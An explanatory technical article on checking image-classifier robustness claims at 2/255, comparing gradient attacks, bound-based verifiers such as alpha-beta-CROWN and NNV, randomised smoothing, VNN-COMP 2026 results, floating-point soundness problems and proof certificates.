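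If AutoAttack finds nothing, the answer is still "unknown". A failed gradient attack is stronger evidence of robustness for some networks than for others. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), a report on the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, describes a deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple, which runs PGD and then tries a quick proof. On 200 CIFAR-100 problems, SuperSimple found 33 adversarial examples, as many as any other tool. Another set of problems, based on *SoundnessBench* (2024), contains counterexamples that its designers made hard for PGD to find. SuperSimple found none of these, while alpha-beta-CROWN found 45.

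### Bound-based verifiers on VGG-16

Alpha-beta-CROWN needs the network's weights. It computes linear upper and lower bounds on each layer's outputs, tightens them by gradient ascent, and uses branch and bound if they are still too loose. The method scales to large networks because most of this work can run on graphics processors.

VNN-COMP runs all tools on rented machines of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 there were 13 tools, and alpha-beta-CROWN won, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

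One benchmark has 18 problems on VGG-16. Their perturbation regions range from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The time limits total six hours, an average of 20 minutes per problem.

| Tool | Solved | Time on the first 15 problems | Time on the last three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 18 | 9–26 seconds | 1,051–1,103 seconds |
| Vibecheck | 16 | 35–36 seconds | 1,059 seconds for one, two unsolved |
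| PyRAT | 15 | 35–59 seconds | unsolved |
| NeuralSAT | 15 | 46–63 seconds | unsolved |

All of these answers were proofs of robustness. This is a large advance over 2018, when the only VGG-16 result that resembled a proof was DLV's unsound "safe" verdict for one street sign.

However, it doesn't show that alpha-beta-CROWN can prove the tester's claim. Ladner and colleagues describe how many values may change in the VGG-16 problems but not by how much, and a region in which every value in the image may change is easy to verify if the changes are small enough.

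Results at exactly 2/255 exist for much smaller networks. Kaulen, one of the competition's organizers, ran alpha-beta-CROWN on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for two seven-layer networks, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 6.6% of the images for the standard network and 14.3% for a wider version. The timeouts on the wider network alone used more than 16 days of computing. Both networks had been through certified training, which makes a network easier to verify. An ordinary VGG-16 has had no such training and takes 49 times as many input values, so a proof at 2/255 is unlikely to succeed on most photographs.

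The competition also included ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that uses ideas from ABONN and combines Monte-Carlo tree search with several other techniques. ACT entered the VGG-16 benchmark and solved none of the 18 problems. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, also solved none, although its developers had verified VGG-16 on other regions years before.

### How a small region makes a large network manageable

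The number of neurons that can switch between active and inactive matters more for verification than the total number of neurons. Changing one pixel affects only a tiny share of the neurons in VGG-16's first layer. The effect spreads in later layers, but if it is small enough, most neurons there keep their state.

NNV is a reachability tool that computes the set of all outputs a network can produce from a region of inputs. Verivital Labs' *NNV Design Studio* lists robustness checks for VGG-16 and VGG-19 under two attacks, FGSM and DeepFool. For VGG-19 under FGSM, NNV computed exact output ranges and generated counterexamples.

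These checks restrict the region to a line. An attack first produces a fixed pattern of noise, and the region then consists of the images

original + *a* × noise

where only the number *a* varies. Every value in the picture may change, but all of them move together, so the region has one dimension instead of 150,528.

A toy network shows why a line is so much easier. Let *a* run from 0 to 0.1, and let the correct class's lead be

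ReLU(0.3 − 0.5*a*) − 2 × ReLU(0.4*a* − 0.02).

The first neuron stays active throughout. The second switches on at *a* = 0.05, so the lead follows one straight line from *a* = 0 to 0.05 and another from 0.05 to 0.1. Each line is lowest at one of its ends, so it is enough to check *a* = 0, 0.05 and 0.1. The leads there are 0.3, 0.275 and 0.21, all positive, so the label is the same for all of the infinitely many images in this range.

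On a real network, a longer line crosses more of these switching points, so one of NNV's VGG-16 examples uses an extremely short line, with *a* no larger than 0.00000002. If the noise changes each value by at most 1, no value moves by more than about a 200,000th of a brightness level, which is too small a change for an ordinary image file to store.

A proof of this kind covers only one noise pattern. It can be useful for studying a particular attack, but it can't establish a claim about every change of up to 2/255.

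NNV now also has a probabilistic mode, which *NNV3* (2026) describes as more scalable because it draws samples instead of tracking every possible output. The mode's guarantee limits how often the network fails on randomly drawn images. This is much weaker than a proof of robustness, because adversarial examples may fill only a billionth of the region and an attacker doesn't choose at random.

### Randomised smoothing

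Randomised smoothing gets a guarantee by changing the classifier. The program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the image, classifies many noisy copies, and returns the most common label. If a noisy copy gets this label with probability at least *p*, and *p* is above one half, the returned label stays the same at every L2 distance below

σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed value stays below with probability *p*. For σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the distance is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

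The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on networks of any size. The program estimates *p* from samples, which leaves a small chance, often set at 0.1%, that the guarantee is wrong. Classifying 100,000 noisy copies of an image takes about eight minutes at 200 per second.

The distance measure is the obstacle to the tester's claim. Moving all 150,528 values by 2/255 produces an L2 distance of 3.04. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the sample only supports a *p* of 0.99993, for which Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 3.81. The noise would then need a standard deviation σ of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which would obscure the picture. On a CIFAR-10 image, the same limit per value allows an L2 distance of only 0.43, so σ = 0.25 is enough whenever *p* is at least 0.96.

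The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. A company that wants to rely on it has to deploy that classifier, which takes longer to run, and normally has to train the network on noisy images first.

### Which method to try first

The costs in the table assume 200 pictures per second, except for the competition times.

| Method | Access needed | Possible answers | Largest demonstrated use | Cost per photograph |
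|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search over image changes | outputs | adversarial example or "unknown" | four VGG-16 pictures, 113–287 moves each | 30 seconds for 20 rollouts of 300 moves |
| AutoAttack | gradients | adversarial example or "unknown" | ImageNet networks, all values changed | up to about a minute |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | weights | proof, adversarial example or "unknown" | 18 VGG-16 problems, up to all values changed | 9 seconds to 18 minutes |
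| NNV | weights | proof, adversarial example or "unknown" | VGG-16 and VGG-19 along a line | depends on the length of the line |
| Randomised smoothing | outputs | L2 guarantee for a smoothed classifier, with a small chance of error | ImageNet networks | about 8 minutes |

AutoAttack should come first, because it takes little compute and a single adversarial example disproves the robustness claim. If it finds none, alpha-beta-CROWN may be able to prove the claim. If the full claim can't be proved, the tester can try a smaller limit on the size of the changes or allow changes to only part of the picture. A tester who sees only the classifier's outputs can run Square Attack by itself. Tree search suits different questions, such as how few pixels can change the label and in which part of the picture, but newer sparse attacks are probably stronger even for those.

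### When a verifier is wrong

A verifier may prove a statement about exact arithmetic, but the real network rounds its numbers. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last digit. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is therefore 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts first. Two computers running the same network can do the arithmetic in different orders and get different labels.

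Someone can deliberately build a network whose rounding errors hide an adversarial example from the verifier. *Fooling a complete neural network verifier*, cited in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), is about such an attack. In ordinary networks rounding errors are tiny, so they matter mainly when the proved margin is close to zero. A margin bound of 0.1 is fairly safe, but one of 0.000001 could be an artefact of rounding.

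Ordinary programming errors are a more common problem. VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one, or for a claimed counterexample that fails the organizers' check. In 2026 a new tool, Agate, received 955 of these penalties and came last. Its author traced many of them to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, and has since fixed it. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, received 94 penalties, and alpha-beta-CROWN received one.

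False proofs are harder to catch, because the organizers can refute one only if another tool finds a counterexample or they know the answer in advance. On a vision transformer benchmark, ACT received full marks for reporting proofs for all 200 problems, often after about one second, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123. Before the competition, the alpha-beta-CROWN team had removed most images for which PGD could find an adversarial example, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT's proofs may have been correct, but on a different benchmark it received penalties on seven of the eight problems that have counterexamples.

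The VGG-16 benchmark has the same weakness, since no tool found a counterexample there. Four tools agree on 15 of the proofs, which is reassuring, although some of these tools share techniques. Two proofs come from alpha-beta-CROWN alone.

### Checking adversarial examples and proofs

Anyone with access to the network can check an adversarial example in four steps:

1. Confirm that the network labels the original photograph correctly.
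2. Save the altered picture in the format that the real system uses, and load it again. Rounding to whole brightness levels can undo the attack.
3. Measure the largest change to any value, which must not exceed 2/255.
4. Run the deployed network on the loaded picture, including any resizing, and confirm that the label is wrong.

VNN-COMP tightened its check on counterexamples in 2026. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the stated region, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a claim and the other refuted it. The organizers now require the input to lie exactly within the region and run it on a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the example no longer counts against tools that reported a proof.

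Checking a proof takes more work. For each sub-problem, the verifier has to show that a set of linear constraints has no solution. It can do this with a Farkas certificate, a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction. For example, the constraints *x* ≤ 1, *y* ≤ 2 and *x* + *y* ≥ 4 have no solution, because adding the first two gives *x* + *y* ≤ 3, which contradicts the third. Each constraint is used once, so the certificate is "1, 1, 1". Checking the multipliers takes only multiplication and addition, even though finding them may take a long search.

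*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes a checker that uses exact fractions, so rounding in the original solver can't affect the result. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. Checking VGG-16 still takes a lot of computation, because constraints that describe every layer would contain billions of coefficients for each sub-problem. The checker must also confirm that the sub-problems together cover the whole region.

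VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates, but Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal. Even a perfect certificate in exact fractions describes an idealized network, not the actual program, which rounds its calculations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) works on the program itself. It provides 912 pieces of code, from single activation functions to whole networks, with known answers for testing verifiers.

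### Reading a tree-search report

Eight details determine how much a tree-search result means. An invented report illustrates them.

A team tests VGG-16 on 50 photographs that it labels correctly. Their tree search can change any colour value by up to 2/255, in steps of 2/255, and uses 49 equal square patches as features. The search runs once per photograph for ten minutes, evaluating the network 200 times per second, and finds adversarial examples for four photographs. The team concludes that VGG-16 is "92% robust at 2/255". It also reports that one of the other photographs has a certified L2 radius of 0.01, based on a margin of 0.4 and a Lipschitz constant of 20 for each class.

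| Detail | What to ask | The invented report |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Which values may change, and how far? | all 150,528, by up to 2/255 |
| Distance | Is the measure the same throughout? | no: L-infinity for the search, L2 for the certificate |
| Step size | Which allowed changes can the search not make? | any change of 1/255 |
| Feature partition | Does it cover the picture, and are some pixels hard to reach? | covers everything evenly |
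| Budget | How many network runs, and how long is a rollout? | 120,000 runs per photograph; rollout length missing |
| Seeds | How many searches, and how much do they differ? | one search |
| Baseline attack | What does a gradient attack find on the same pictures? | not tried |
| Lipschitz constant | Does it come from the weights or from samples? | largest rate seen between 10,000 pairs of images |

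The missing rollout length is the most serious gap. A play leaves the region as soon as it moves the same value twice in the same direction. There are 301,056 possible moves, and a random play repeats one after about 690 moves on average, as in the birthday problem. A typical rollout therefore changes less than 0.5% of the values, and the budget allows only about 170 rollouts. The search never came near the images in which most values have changed, where a gradient attack would search.

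The certificate adds almost nothing, because an L2 radius of 0.01 allows each value to change by less than a hundredth of a brightness level if all values change equally. Even this small radius is unproved, because the constant of 20 is only the steepest change the team observed.

The four adversarial examples are valid even if the search was flawed, provided they pass the four checks above. The other 46 photographs are undecided, so the team can conclude only that VGG-16 is robust at 2/255 on at most 92% of the photographs. Running AutoAttack on those 46 would take less than an hour and would probably lower this bound sharply.
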